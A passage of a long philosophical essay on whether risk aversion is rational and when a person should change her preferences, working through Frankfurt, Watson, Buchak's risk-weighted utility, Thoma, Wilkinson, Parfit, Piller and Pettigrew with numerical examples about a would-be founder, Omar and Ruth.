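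The commenters traced their disagreement to what each meant by a value. The second counted only features of the future that directly affect a person's well-being, which excludes an attitude to risk by definition. The first suggested that risk aversion might instead be part of how a person evaluates gambles, for example by raising probabilities to a power greater than one. If a person squares the probability of the better outcome and gives the remaining weight to the worse one, an even chance of the better outcome counts as a quarter, as it does for Omar. If the founder evaluated gambles this way, her 40% chance of success would count as 16%, and the company would score 41.2. She would then prefer the job even without fear. Her complaint about fear therefore depends on 58 being her considered score for the company.

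### Why should the wish to be bold have more authority?

Frankfurt's account has a problem even if 58 is her considered score. Watson pointed out in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is just another desire. The founder wants to stay, wants to leave, and wants to be moved by her desire to leave. Why should the third desire settle the conflict between the other two? She could also want to be moved by the third, but the same question would arise about that new desire.

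Frankfurt recognized that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever. He answered that when a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires, no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to ask further questions doesn't explain why the commitment has any authority. Frankfurt also allowed that a person may form second-order volitions without thinking seriously about what is at stake. Someone who decides after a few drinks that he wants his reckless desires to guide his actions would have a second-order volition, but it's hard to see why his sober caution should give way to it.

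Watson's solution is to distinguish valuing something from merely desiring it. He describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Emotions like fear consist partly of such impulses, which arise regardless of what the person judges to be good. A person's values, by contrast, are the principles and aims she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good life.

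On this view, the founder's wish to be bolder has authority only because she judges the company most worth pursuing. People usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them. Once the founder has concluded that it is the company, her reasons for starting it are also reasons to want her fear not to stop her. Someone who wished to be bolder but saw no value in anything boldness would let him do would have no such reasons.

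Watson argues that a person's values have more authority than her fear because she can reject some values only by relying on others. If she rejected all of them, she would have no point of view from which to decide anything. She can disown a fear without losing that point of view. This is a good argument when the fear conflicts with everything she would defend on reflection. But if she would also defend security as part of a good life, security is one of her values and should already be included in her scores.

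It can be hard to tell what a person would defend on reflection. Watson notes that a desire can make someone think its object worthwhile for only as long as the desire lasts. The founder should distrust any pessimism about whether her company will succeed if she feels it only on nights when she has the resignation letter open, and any optimism if she feels it only in the week after a conference for entrepreneurs.

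The philosopher Charles Taylor, in another essay in the same collection, describes a different reason for opposing fear. People compare how much they want things, but they also judge some of their desires to be noble or base. Someone may resist an impulse to run away because running away would be cowardly, whatever its other consequences. The founder might want to resign for this reason even if the company were only slightly better than the job. Whether this is a good reason depends on whether "cowardly" accurately describes keeping a salaried job. Taylor observes that people can describe the same struggle in rival ways, and that some of these descriptions may be mistaken.

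She may also have learned from other people to call it cowardly. Watson warns that an attitude that comes only from upbringing can look like a value, because people express it in moral language and feel guilty when they act against it. He gives the example of a person who can't shake her aversion to divorce although she no longer sees any reason to stay married. If the founder's friends all run companies and talk about employees with pity, her wish to be bold could be an attitude of this kind, and her supposed fear could be the better guide to what she values. Her caution could equally have come from parents who worried about money.

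Asking where each attitude came from won't settle the question, since people acquire most of their values from others. Appealing to the founder's considered values can't fully protect her from manipulation either. Watson objects to Frankfurt that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions, and he admits that his own theory faces the same difficulty. The founder can at least ask whether she would still choose the company if nobody she knew would ever hear about it. If she wouldn't, a good deal of the 58 points probably comes from other people's admiration, and she should decide how much that is worth to her before she tries to get rid of her fear.

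## The view that risk aversion is reasonable and should be kept

The founder's score of 58 for the company is a probability-weighted average. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak denies that a rational person has to choose the option with the highest average. The founder might accept the same scores and odds, feel no fear, and still reasonably keep her job.

### How much the worst outcome counts

Buchak treats decision theory as an account of how to take good means to one's ends. To choose between means, a person has to judge how much she values the possible outcomes and how likely each act is to bring them about. Buchak argues that she must also decide how far to give up the chance of something excellent to make sure of something fairly good, and that her values and probabilities don't settle this. Under expected utility theory, everyone must settle it the same way, by comparing the probability-weighted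 average value of each act's outcomes. Buchak thinks each person may settle it for herself, just as she may decide for herself what to value.

For a gamble with two outcomes, her formula is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

Here u is utility, p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is the person's *risk function*, which turns that probability into a weight. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the possible improvement gets less weight than its probability.

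Omar, who gives extra weight to worse outcomes, has the risk function r(p) = p². With utility equal to pounds, his value for the £100 toss is

£0 + (½)² × £100 = £25.

Buchak does limit r, which must be 0 for an impossible outcome and 1 for a certain one, and must never fall as the probability rises. A gamble is therefore never worth less than its worst outcome, and raising the chance of a better outcome never lowers its value. So Omar, unlike Ines, prefers a coin toss for £50 or £60, which he values at £52.50, to £50 for sure. These limits still allow a person to ignore every improvement that isn't certain, so that a 99% chance of £100 is worth no more to her than a 1% chance. Requiring r to rise with every increase in probability would rule out such preferences.

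Omar cares more about what happens if things go badly. That doesn't make him a pessimist either, because he thinks heads is just as likely when it would cost him money as when it would win him some.

Ruth's square-root curve gives the same £25, but she and Omar value the toss differently if it pays £100 or £200 instead. Omar values it at £100 + ¼ × £100 = £125. For Ruth, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 14.14 = 12.07, which is the utility of about £145.71. Adding £100 to both prizes leaves Omar's certainty equivalent £25 below the average, whereas Ruth's is now only about £4 below it. Buchak proves that a person's preferences determine her risk function separately from her utilities if those preferences meet certain conditions, which are somewhat weaker than those of expected utility theory.

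So Ruth could lose most of her caution about sums of this size by saving some money, without changing her preferences, but saving wouldn't help Omar.

A founder with Omar's attitude to risk, who scores the company at 41.2, would want at least a 53% chance of success before resigning, while someone who averages would want about 29%. On Buchak's view, neither is making a mistake.

This does not show that the founder *ought* to keep such an attitude, since Buchak considers averaging perfectly rational too. It does remove one reason for getting rid of the attitude, namely that it is irrational. The founder's reason for keeping it would have to come from the evaluative argument. By her present ranking, becoming neutral about risk would lead her to give up 50 for something worth 41.2.

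### Is Omar consistent?

Suppose that a coin toss pays Omar nothing on heads and £170 on tails. He would be just willing to give up £30 on tails for £10 on heads, since both versions are worth £42.50 to him. If the toss instead pays £100 on heads and £70 on tails, he refuses the same trade, because it would lower the value from £77.50 to £57.50. Since he claims to care about every pound equally, he needs to explain why £10 on heads makes up for £30 on tails in the first case but not in the second.

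Buchak answers that the £10 is worth the same to him in both tosses, but it raises his worst possible result in the first and his best in the second. She compares this with dividing money among people. Someone might approve of taking a larger sum from the richest person to give a smaller one to the poorest, and disapprove of the same transfer in the other direction, without being confused about what money is worth.

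In *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World* (1988), the psychologist Robyn Dawes also compared gambles with incomes. He described two distributions of "personal value" with the same average and variance (a measure of spread). In the first, most outcomes are a little below average and a few are far above it. In the second, most are a little above average and a few are far below it. If these were incomes in a society, Dawes would prefer the first, partly because the poorest people would be less far behind. He saw no reason not to feel the same about the possible outcomes of his own choices. But if personal value is utility, expected utility theory requires him to be indifferent between the two.

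Here is a pair of gambles with these shapes:

- Gamble A pays £90 with a probability of 90% and £190 with a probability of 10%.
- Gamble B pays £110 with a probability of 90% and £10 with a probability of 10%.

A and B both pay £100 on average, and their variances are equal. In an online discussion of Dawes's argument, one reader replied that a concave utility function already accounts for preferring A. Ruth is an example, since she values A at about £98.34 and B at about £95.17 and satisfies every condition of the standard theory. Dawes would have to say that the numbers stand for utility, not pounds. The reader answered that nobody has intuitions about utility as such, and that people who look at the two distributions imagine money, or an amount of something nice, and then apply a caution that the utility numbers should already include.

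This reply works against anyone who thinks the intuition alone refutes expected utility theory, but it is weaker against Buchak. She can measure a person's utilities without assuming that the person averages them, and can then ask whether the person also cares about the shape of the distribution.

Omar doesn't share Dawes's preference. He values A at £90 + 0.01 × £100 and B at £10 + 0.81 × £100, so both are worth £91 to him. Someone with the steeper function r(p) = p³ would value A at £90.10 and B at £82.90. Whether people who give extra weight to bad outcomes are especially averse to rare disasters therefore depends on the exact shape of the function.

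### Risk and information

Some caution makes sense even for a person who judges gambles by their expected utility. kilobug (2012) points out in *Is risk aversion really irrational ?* that a person who takes a gamble knows less about her situation until the gamble is settled, and may make worse decisions in the meantime.

The essay's example is a collector who has 9 paperclips and whose utility is the square root of the number she owns. She can take 7 more for certain or toss a coin for 18 more. She can then give up 9 paperclips for a 20% chance of winning 100. If the coin lands before she decides about the second bet, she should toss it and make the second bet only if she wins. This plan has an expected utility of about 4.28, against 4.19 for taking the 7 paperclips and then betting. If the coin lands only after she has to decide, the second bet is too risky to combine with the toss, and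 tossing without it has an expected utility of only 4.10. So she should take the 7 paperclips instead, although the odds and her utility function haven't changed.

The founder might spend two years not knowing whether she can afford to buy a house or have a child. This uncertainty is a drawback of starting the company, and she should include it in her scores. But it gives her no reason to avoid gambles that are settled immediately, as one of kilobug's readers noted.

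Buchak's kind of caution can instead lead a person to refuse information. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a lottery with 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. Someone with Omar's attitude values the risky option at $990.10, so they choose the safe one.

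Suppose she can first find out, for free, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $2,000. She values this at about $1,653, so she will switch to the risky option. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, which she now ranks lower, so she would rather not know.

Buchak explains this by noting that true information can still lead a person to a worse result. In this case it might persuade her to switch when she holds ticket 1. For someone who averages, the possible benefit of free information always makes up for this risk, but for someone more cautious it may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that such a person can be right to avoid evidence even when she only wants accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept this or to conclude that Buchak's kind of caution is irrational.

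Anyone who draws the second conclusion has to reject a common pair of preferences. Suppose that tickets 12 to 100 now pay nothing under either option. The first option is worth $12.10 to the same person and the second $20, so she now prefers the second. The economist Maurice Allais made this pattern of choices famous in 1953. It violates the independence condition because the options still differ only on tickets 1 to 11. But it is easy to see why people choose this way, since the first option offered certainty in the original lottery and no longer does.

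She could also avoid the problem by deciding in advance to take the safe $1,000 whatever she learns. The information would then neither harm nor help her.

### One bet or many

Suppose someone offers Omar an even chance of winning £250 or losing £100. He would win £75 on average, but he values the bet at

−£100 + (½)² × £350 = −£12.50,

so he refuses it. Now suppose that he can take two such bets as a package. He has one chance in four of losing £200, two in four of winning £150, and one in four of winning £500. When a gamble has more than two outcomes, Buchak starts with the worst and adds each step up to the next, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far. Omar therefore values the package at

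−£200 + (¾)² × £350 + (¼)² × £350 = £18.75,

and he accepts it. The larger the package, the closer he comes to valuing each bet at its average of £75:

| Bets in the package | Omar's value per bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | −£12.50 |
| 2 | £9.38 |
| 10 | £44.17 |
| 100 | £65.14 |

In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma (2019) argues that this undermines Buchak's theory. She discusses a colleague of Paul Samuelson's who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Buchak's theory seems to make sense of these choices, which is hard to do with an ordinary utility function. A person with Omar's attitude values one of these bets at −$25 and a hundred of them at more than $4,000.

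But people's lives are already full of small gambles. Thoma mentions choosing between cycling to work and taking an unreliable train, or between a bland restaurant and one that is sometimes wonderful and sometimes awful. Samuelson's bet would have been one more gamble in a very long series. If the colleague had considered the series as a whole, he should have accepted the single bet too. Thoma concludes that, where stakes are small, Buchak's cautious people should behave almost exactly as if they judged gambles by their average value.

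She assumes that a rational person tries to make the choice she would make if she considered all the decisions of her life together. She also assumes that this person is *resolute*, meaning that she picks the best plan at the start and carries it out.

A risk-averse person can find it hard to follow his own best plan when he makes bets one at a time. Suppose Omar learns the result of his first bet before deciding whether to make the second. His best plan, worth about £21.88 to him, is to stop if he wins the first bet and bet again if he loses. But if he loses, he will prefer to stop, because he values the single remaining bet at −£12.50. He can follow his plan only by overriding that preference. If he expects to give in to it, he will treat the first bet as a single bet and refuse that too. He would even pay up to £18.75 for a contract that bound him to make both bets, even though he could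 make both without paying.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stick to a plan in these circumstances. Thoma thinks it can be, because on Buchak's view a person's goals are given by her utilities for outcomes, and sticking to the plan need not conflict with those goals. Critics object that sticking to the plan requires a person to choose something she doesn't prefer. Omar's situation is at least a difficulty for the view that overriding a preference is always self-defeating, since he overrides his ranking at one moment to carry out a plan that the same attitude to risk recommended.

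Omar can accept the packages without changing his attitude to risk, as long as he considers his bets together. Every figure in the table comes from the same risk function. If he instead became neutral about risk, he would also accept a single bet when no others were coming, which he now regards as a loss.

Thoma anticipates a response like this and thinks it considerably weakens Buchak's position. If Omar considers all his bets together and sticks to his plans, his caution will hardly ever show in his small decisions. If he is free to group the bets as he likes, or to abandon his plans, the same risk function is compatible with accepting all, some or none of them. The function would then give him little guidance and would no longer describe a steady trait such as prudence.

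### Large and rare decisions

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022), Wilkinson defends Buchak's side. He accepts the mathematical core of the objection and proves a general version of it. If two options differ in their average value and the risk function has no sudden jumps, a cautious person will favour the higher average when the choice is repeated often enough, or when she makes it only once but enough other gambles follow. His defence is that the number of repetitions or later gambles needed can be very large.

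In Wilkinson's main example, a $50 donation to one charity is certain to cure one person of blindness, while $50 to another has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The risky donation cures slightly more people on average, 1.01 against 1. A preprint of the article says that someone with Omar's attitude would switch to the risky charity at 11 donations, which looks like a slip. Eleven safe donations cure eleven people, but by Buchak's formula eleven risky ones are worth only about 1.1 cures to him. He would still choose the safe charity for a series of 10,000 donations and would switch only at over 300,000. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case, because nobody makes that many donations.

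When the risky option has a bigger advantage, as Omar's bets do, a much shorter series is enough. Wilkinson replies that a person with a more extreme attitude could still refuse, and that such attitudes aren't so extreme in practice if all they produce is mild caution in everyday decisions. The second claim is hard to accept given what these attitudes imply about other choices. To refuse a package of ten of his bets, Omar would need a risk function of about r(p) = p⁸, which would lead him to value the coin toss for £100 at 39 pence.

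Wilkinson is more convincing about decisions that are large and rare. Thoma's conclusion concerns small stakes, but most people choose a career only a few times, and very few ever decide whether to start a war. A long series of small gambles does little to offset one such decision. Wilkinson argues that if Buchak's theory gives different advice in just these cases, it is a real alternative to averaging, because choosing correctly matters most in them.

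The founder's decision is of this kind. Suppose she has Omar's risk function and also expects 100 independent chance events in her life, each equally likely to add or subtract one point on her scale. If she considers the company together with these events, its value to her rises from 41.2 to about 43.9, still below the job's 50. The company would become the better choice only with roughly 1,300 such events.

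Suppose an investor has the same attitude to risk as she does and uses the same scale, but owns a hundredth of each of 100 companies like hers, which succeed or fail independently. He would value his holding at about 56. He could sincerely tell her that companies like hers are worth backing, and she could agree with him about the odds and about risk, yet keeping her job could still be better by her own standards.

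## When changing a preference serves the preferences one already has

A person can be quite content with how she ranks gambles and still have good reason to change the ranking. An agent that judges the future by its present utility function will refuse to alter that function only if two things hold. Its preferences must affect the world only through its choices, and those choices must go well by its present standard if it stays as it is. For people, one or the other often fails:

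- Having the preference may be unpleasant. A man who wants his savings to be perfectly safe may lie awake whenever he has to invest any of them.
- Other people may respond to it. A shopkeeper whose neighbours all know that he would pay almost anything to avoid a fight will probably receive more threats than a shopkeeper who wouldn't.
- It may make a person's later choices worse by her present standard. A woman who plans to hold her shares until she retires may know that in the first crash she will want to sell them all.

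Omar's caution gets in his way like this when he is offered two bets separately and refuses each, though he would accept them as a package. A pill that made him neutral about risk for one afternoon would lead him to take both bets, so it would be worth as much to him as a contract binding him to do so.

### When the fear itself is a cost

Suppose Ruth, with her square-root curve, also loses 1 unit of utility to fear while she waits for the result of a gamble. Someone offers her a choice between £20 for sure and the usual coin toss for £100. The £20 has a utility of 4.47. The toss has an expected utility of 5, minus 1 for the fear, which leaves 4, so she takes the £20.

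If treatment removed the fear, she would choose the toss, for an expected utility of 5. That is about 0.53 better by her own standard, the same improvement as raising the sure sum from £20 to £25. The treatment would leave her utility function unchanged.

How much she gains depends on what else she could have:

| Sure sum on offer | Ruth's choice with the fear | Her choice without it | Gain by her present utility |
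|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | the toss (4) | the toss (5) | 1 |
| £20 | £20 (4.47) | the toss (5) | 0.53 |
| £36 | £36 (6) | £36 (6) | 0 |

Unlike the pill that straightened Ruth's curve, this treatment sometimes helps her and never hurts her. The proof that the pill never helped and sometimes hurt compared what she would choose with what her changed self would choose from the same options. But the treatment gives her a new option, which is to toss the coin calmly.

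A defender of the original argument could correctly answer that fear is an emotion, and that Ruth hasn't changed any preference by getting rid of it. But suppose the only treatment available also makes her care about every pound equally. She would then choose the toss in all three rows, including the last, where it is a full unit worse by her present curve. If the three offers are equally likely, she is still about 0.18 units ahead on average. So she should accept the treatment, knowing that it will change her preferences and that she will sometimes choose badly as a result. But she should turn it down if she expects most of her offers to be around £36.

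### When other people respond to the preference

The best-known example of gaining from other people's responses comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, and the philosopher Parfit (1984) retells it in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from identifying him. The man has a drug at hand that will make him wildly irrational for a short time. He takes it and begins asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture no longer affect what he does. The robber can't get the safe open, and his best course is to leave before the police arrive.

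The drug is risky because the man might hurt his children himself while under its influence. Parfit thinks this risk is small compared with the danger the drug averts, and that on any plausible theory the man would be irrational not to make himself irrational.

Parfit uses the case to defend what he calls the Self-interest Theory against a common objection, though he doesn't accept the theory himself. On this theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. Many people would be worse off if they always acted in their own interests than if they had some other set of motives. Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer who cares so much about the quality of her books that she works herself into exhaustion. She would be better off on any given day if she stopped earlier. But she could only bring herself to stop if she cared less about the books, and then she would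 find the work dull, which would be worse for her overall. The theory therefore implies that Kate should keep a motive that will lead her to do things that are irrational by the theory's own standard.

The objection is that no theory can demand the impossible, and Kate can't always do what this theory says she should. Parfit replies that the man in the robbery will act irrationally for a while if he takes the drug, but not taking it would also be irrational. An acceptable theory can therefore imply that a person will act irrationally whatever he does. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and says that Kate may regret the exhaustion but can regard the irrationality itself "with complacency".

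Attitudes to risk can matter to other people in less dramatic ways. Suppose Ruth owns a ticket for the £100 toss, has no fear of it, and meets a dealer who can tell exactly how she ranks gambles. The dealer cares only about his average profit and makes one offer, which she can take or leave. The ticket is worth £25 to her, so he offers £26 and she accepts, for a utility of 5.10. If a pill straightened her curve just enough to make the ticket worth £40 to her, he would have to offer about £41, which has a utility of 6.40 on her *present* curve. So she should take the pill, although its only effect on her is to change how she values money.

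She shouldn't take too much of it. If she came to value every pound equally, she would want more than £50 for the ticket, and the dealer can't make a profit at that price. He would walk away, leaving her with the toss, which by her present preferences is a little worse than the £26.

The pill helps only because the dealer can read her preferences. If he had to rely on what she said, she could keep her caution and bluff. Parfit makes the same point about promises. A selfish person needs others to trust him, because nobody makes agreements with a person they expect to cheat. But he might do better by only *appearing* trustworthy and breaking his promises in secret than by becoming trustworthy. Parfit therefore has to suppose that people are "transparent", meaning that they can't lie convincingly. Most people can lie convincingly some of the time. An investor may notice that the founder is frightened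 and offer her worse terms, but she can also practice hiding her fear.

### Is it rational to act on a preference acquired for its benefits?

Suppose Ruth takes the pill, and the dealer forgets about it and offers her £36 for the ticket. The ticket is now worth £40 to her, so she refuses. By her old utility curve, she has turned down a utility of 6 for an expected utility of 5. Was it rational to refuse?

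David Gauthier held that if it is in a person's interests to be disposed to act in some way, it is rational for him to act on that disposition. Parfit (2001) argues against him that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In his main example, which he first gave in 1984, two men are on a desert island. One has a bomb that could blow up the island and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He uses the bomb to enslave the other man. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and believes that ignoring them is rational. Each man can tell what the other is disposed to do, so there is no longer any point in threatening the former slave. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the other man gives him a coconut he has just picked. The former slave refuses, as he is now disposed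 to, and both men die.

It was rational to become a person who ignores threats, because the benefit was large and nearly certain and the risk was small. But Parfit thinks that dying for a coconut is plainly irrational, and that the good reasons for acquiring the belief do not make it true.

This seems right about the island, where the man still wants to live and his refusal is disastrous by that standard. Its implications for Ruth are less clear. Besides adopting a belief about which choices are rational, she has come to value money differently, and by her new curve £36 isn't enough. The Self-interest Theory has a fixed standard, what is actually good for her, for judging both the pill and the refusal. Expected utility theory has no such standard, so the pill is rational by her old curve and the refusal is rational by her new one.

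### Reasons for wanting and reasons for what is wanted

The dealer gives Ruth a reason to take the pill. Before she takes it, does he also give her a reason to prefer the toss to £36?

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes between reasons that come from the object of a desire and reasons that come from having the desire. Piller (2006), in *Kinds of Practical Reasons*, calls these content-related and attitude-related reasons. A farmer who wants rain because his crops need it has a content-related reason. He also has an attitude-related reason if everyone around him longs for rain and would think him odd for not wanting it.

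Piller illustrates the difference with Sen's story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells the other to choose, and the other takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. When asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one, and the other boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Piller explains that the large apple is better, but that preferring it is impolite when the choice is up to you. Politeness therefore gives the first boy a reason to prefer the small apple, but only when he is the one choosing. Other reasons can outweigh this one. If someone had treated the small apple with a chemical that the boy was allergic to, he ought to prefer the large one, even if that is impolite.

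Many philosophers deny that there are attitude-related reasons. They would say that the farmer's neighbours give him a reason to *want to want* rain, or to try to want it, but only the good rain would do can be a reason to want rain. Piller replies that if the usefulness of rain is a reason to want it, it would be surprising if the usefulness of wanting it were not also a reason. This reply is rather quick, because the usefulness of believing that one is healthy is no evidence of being healthy, and the established view, as Piller reports in *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006), is that beliefs have no attitude-related reasons at all. He argues there that the considerations behind this view don't carry over to preferences.

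Preferences differ from beliefs in at least one way. Parfit imagines a man with a fatal illness who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is well. The hypnotist also has to make him forget the visit, because he couldn't go on believing he was well if he remembered why he believed it. Preferences often survive this kind of knowledge. Someone who took up running because her doctor insisted may come to love it, even though she remembers why she started. Ruth could likewise remember the pill and go on caring about the extra pounds.

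Piller and his critics can agree that Ruth should take the pill, so their dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. They disagree about whether something is wrong with her preference for £36 before she takes it. The founder might ask the same about her caution if boldness would impress investors. Piller would say she has some reason, unrelated to the company's merits, to prefer it, while his critics would say she has only a reason to wish she preferred it. Either way, she cannot acquire the preference just by noticing that it would be useful.

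### Does it pay to value money linearly?

One argument for getting rid of risk aversion comes from finance. Stuart Armstrong argued in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that people who don't value every pound equally expose themselves to arbitrage, in which a trader makes a guaranteed profit from their preferences.

Suppose one ticket pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and another pays £100 if the same toss lands tails. Anyone who holds both will certainly get £100. Each ticket alone is an even chance of £100, so the two should cost the same, and if both trade freely, each must cost £50. But Ruth, if she has nothing else, will sell one for £26. A trader who buys the heads ticket from her and the tails ticket from somebody like her pays £52 for a certain £100.

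Armstrong allowed that a risk-averse person could keep her concave utility function and act as though it were linear. He thought this was a needless strain, because she would have to watch for traps in every deal. He thought it would be simpler to change her preferences in advance, at least for small sums and things people trade freely.

Forum readers objected that Ruth doesn't need new preferences to get a fair price. With her square-root curve, she already prefers £50 to £26, so if the market will pay her £50, she only needs to know that. She loses money to the trader because she doesn't know the price or has no other buyers, and a person who valued money linearly but didn't know about a buyer offering £80 could lose money in much the same way.

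Someone on the forum also made a stronger claim, that a trader could take all the money of anyone with a curved utility function by repeatedly buying and selling the same tickets. They withdrew it after a reader refuted it with an example using logarithms. Ruth's curve gives the same result. Suppose she holds both tickets and nothing else, so she is certain of £100, with a utility of 10. If she sells the heads ticket for £56.25, she will end up with either £56.25 or £156.25. The square roots of these are 7.5 and 12.5, which average 10, so £56.25 is the lowest price she would accept. She would then sell the tails ticket for as little as £43.75, and the two prices add up to £100. The trader gets nothing for free, because the price Ruth asks for one ticket depends on whether she holds the other. Nau and McCardle (1991) propose the principle that a person shouldn't expose herself to a certain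 loss as a foundation for decision theory, game theory and the theory of markets. Ruth can satisfy this principle without straightening her curve.

The argument also requires someone to take the other side. Every ticket on heads can have a matching ticket on tails, but a farmer whose harvest depends on sunshine may find that nearly everyone else is better off with sunshine too. Investors will want payment for taking on a risk like that, even in a very efficient market.

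*Weird Things About Money*, a later LessWrong post, begins with a similar but more general worry. Cautious people buy insurance and on average pay more for it than they get back, so their money should gradually pass to people who are neutral about risk. The post argues that this is wrong about the long run, using the example of an investment that triples the money half the time and loses all of it the other half. A person who cares only about her average winnings will put in everything she has, every time. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising the rate at which money grows over a long series of bets, a person bets as if her utility were the logarithm of her money. Here she would put in a quarter. Ruth, with her square-root curve, would put in half.

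Here is how the three would do if each started with £100 and had five wins and five losses:

| Utility of money | Share invested each time | A win multiplies money by | A loss multiplies money by | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all of it | 3 | 0 | £0 |
| Square root | half | 2 | ½ | £100 |
| Logarithm | a quarter | 1.5 | 0.75 | £180 |

If Ruth's reason for changing her attitude to money is steady growth, she should become *more* cautious. A person with linear utility has the highest average, about £5,767 after ten rounds, but that average comes from a 1 in 1,024 chance of nearly £6 million and otherwise nothing. As one commenter pointed out, the Kelly bettor deliberately accepts a lower average. Whether that is better depends on whether a person wants a high average or a very good chance of doing fairly well, so the market can't determine which attitude Ruth should have.

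Stuart_Armstrong (2009), in *In conclusion*, limited his own argument in a way that matters more for the founder. He wrote that money-pump arguments don't constrain choices that come up only once, with no trader waiting to exploit them and no long series in which good and bad luck can even out. His example was a research charity whose budget, by his estimate, did more good per dollar the larger it got. The expected-utility calculation might have favored spending its income on rollover lottery tickets, but he would have been very disappointed if it had done so. The founder will probably decide only once whether to leave her job. She can't sell her career on an exchange, but she could sell part of the company, which would reduce her risk without changing her preferences.

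### Preferences before the change and after it

In every case so far, the person used her present preferences to judge the change. It isn't obvious that they should be decisive, since her later self will have to live with the result.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences has made this problem prominent. An experience can teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, such as what a durian tastes like. It can also change what she cares about, as moving to another country may. Becoming a parent often does both, and founding a company might. If the founder can't know what running a company is like, she can still treat this as another uncertainty and estimate from other founders' reports how likely she is to enjoy it. It is harder to say what she should do if she expects her values to change.

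*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values self-direction too much to enjoy police work. But people tend to pick up values that suit their jobs, and she expects that police work would lead her to value conformity more. It would then suit her later values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

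Pettigrew proposes that a person in this position should think of herself as something like a collective of selves with different values. She should keep her present estimates of how likely things are, but score each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves would give it. Suppose that on a scale of 100, Aneri gives conservation work 70 now and would still give it 70 if she took it up. She gives police work 40 now but would give it 72 if she took that up. If her present and future values get equal weight, police work averages 56, so she should choose conservation. She should choose police work only if her future values get more than about 94% of the weight.

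The same method can be used for Ruth's pill, which would make her value money linearly. Suppose she scores £0 as 0 and £100 as 1 both before and after taking it. If she refuses the pill, she takes the £36, which both selves score at 0.6. If she accepts, she takes the toss, which both selves score at 0 or 1 with equal chances, for an average of 0.5. So she should refuse, whatever the weights.

Omar's attitude to risk is harder to handle, because on Buchak's theory it isn't part of his utilities. Pettigrew came to think that this was a serious problem for his proposal. In the blog post *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes to risk*, he describes a patient who has one of two ailments and could have either of two treatments:

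| | Ailment 1 (25% likely) | Ailment 2 (75% likely) | Average utility | Value with Omar's risk function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 7 | 7.75 | 7.19 |
| Treatment 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 6.5 |

A patient who is neutral about risk would choose Treatment 2, and a patient like Omar would choose Treatment 1. Suppose a patient like Omar will become neutral about risk if he has Treatment 1 and it turns out that he had Ailment 2. Perhaps he will feel that his caution did him no good. Which treatment should he have?

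If the treatment were going to change the patient's utilities, he could average the old and new ones separately for each outcome. But a risk function applies to all the possible outcomes of a treatment together. If he has Ailment 1, his present and later risk functions are the same, and if he has Ailment 2, they differ. The two ailments therefore give different averages, and he has to put a value on Treatment 1 before he knows which ailment he has. Pettigrew sees no non-arbitrary way to choose between the averages.

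He considers two ways out. One, adapted from Pietro Cibinel's idea about choosing on other people's behalf, is to minimise the patient's legitimate complaints. A patient has a complaint if he would have chosen the other treatment and it would have been better for him, and the strength of the complaint is how much better it would have been. Treatment 1 gives him a complaint of 3 if he has Ailment 2, and Treatment 2 gives him a complaint of 8 if he has Ailment 1. The average complaint is 2.25 for Treatment 1 and 2 for Treatment 2, which favours Treatment 2. But if he weighs the possible complaints as Omar would, they come to about 2.81 and 3.5, which favours Treatment 1. So he needs to know which attitude to risk to use, which was the original question. He could just avoid the worst possible complaint, but this rule is more cautious than either of his selves and ignores how likely the ailments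 are.

The other way out is to rewrite the utilities so that they already include his attitude to risk. The new utilities can reproduce all his choices, but they are bizarre. In Pettigrew's example, a safe option gives 4 or 5 with equal chances, and rewriting turns the 4 into 6 and the 5 into 2.5, so a person with these utilities would be sorry to get the better result.

Pettigrew leaves the problem unsolved. The patient could fall back on his present attitude and choose Treatment 1, but then his later self would have no say, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

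To average utilities, Pettigrew needs to know how strongly each self wants things, and he measures this by the gambles each self would accept. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that this fails when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers, for example, wouldn't get the same thing from a climb without danger, and a founder might feel similarly about a company that couldn't fail. Pettigrew accepts that willingness to take risks doesn't always reflect strength of desire, but thinks it is usually a good enough measure.

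This method works badly when attitudes to risk change. Omar finds £25 as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing, so the method puts its utility halfway between theirs, even though he cares about every pound equally. If he became neutral about risk, he would find £25 only as good as a 25% chance of £100. By this method, £25 would then have lost half its value to him, although he values money just as he did before.

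### Changes that secure their own approval

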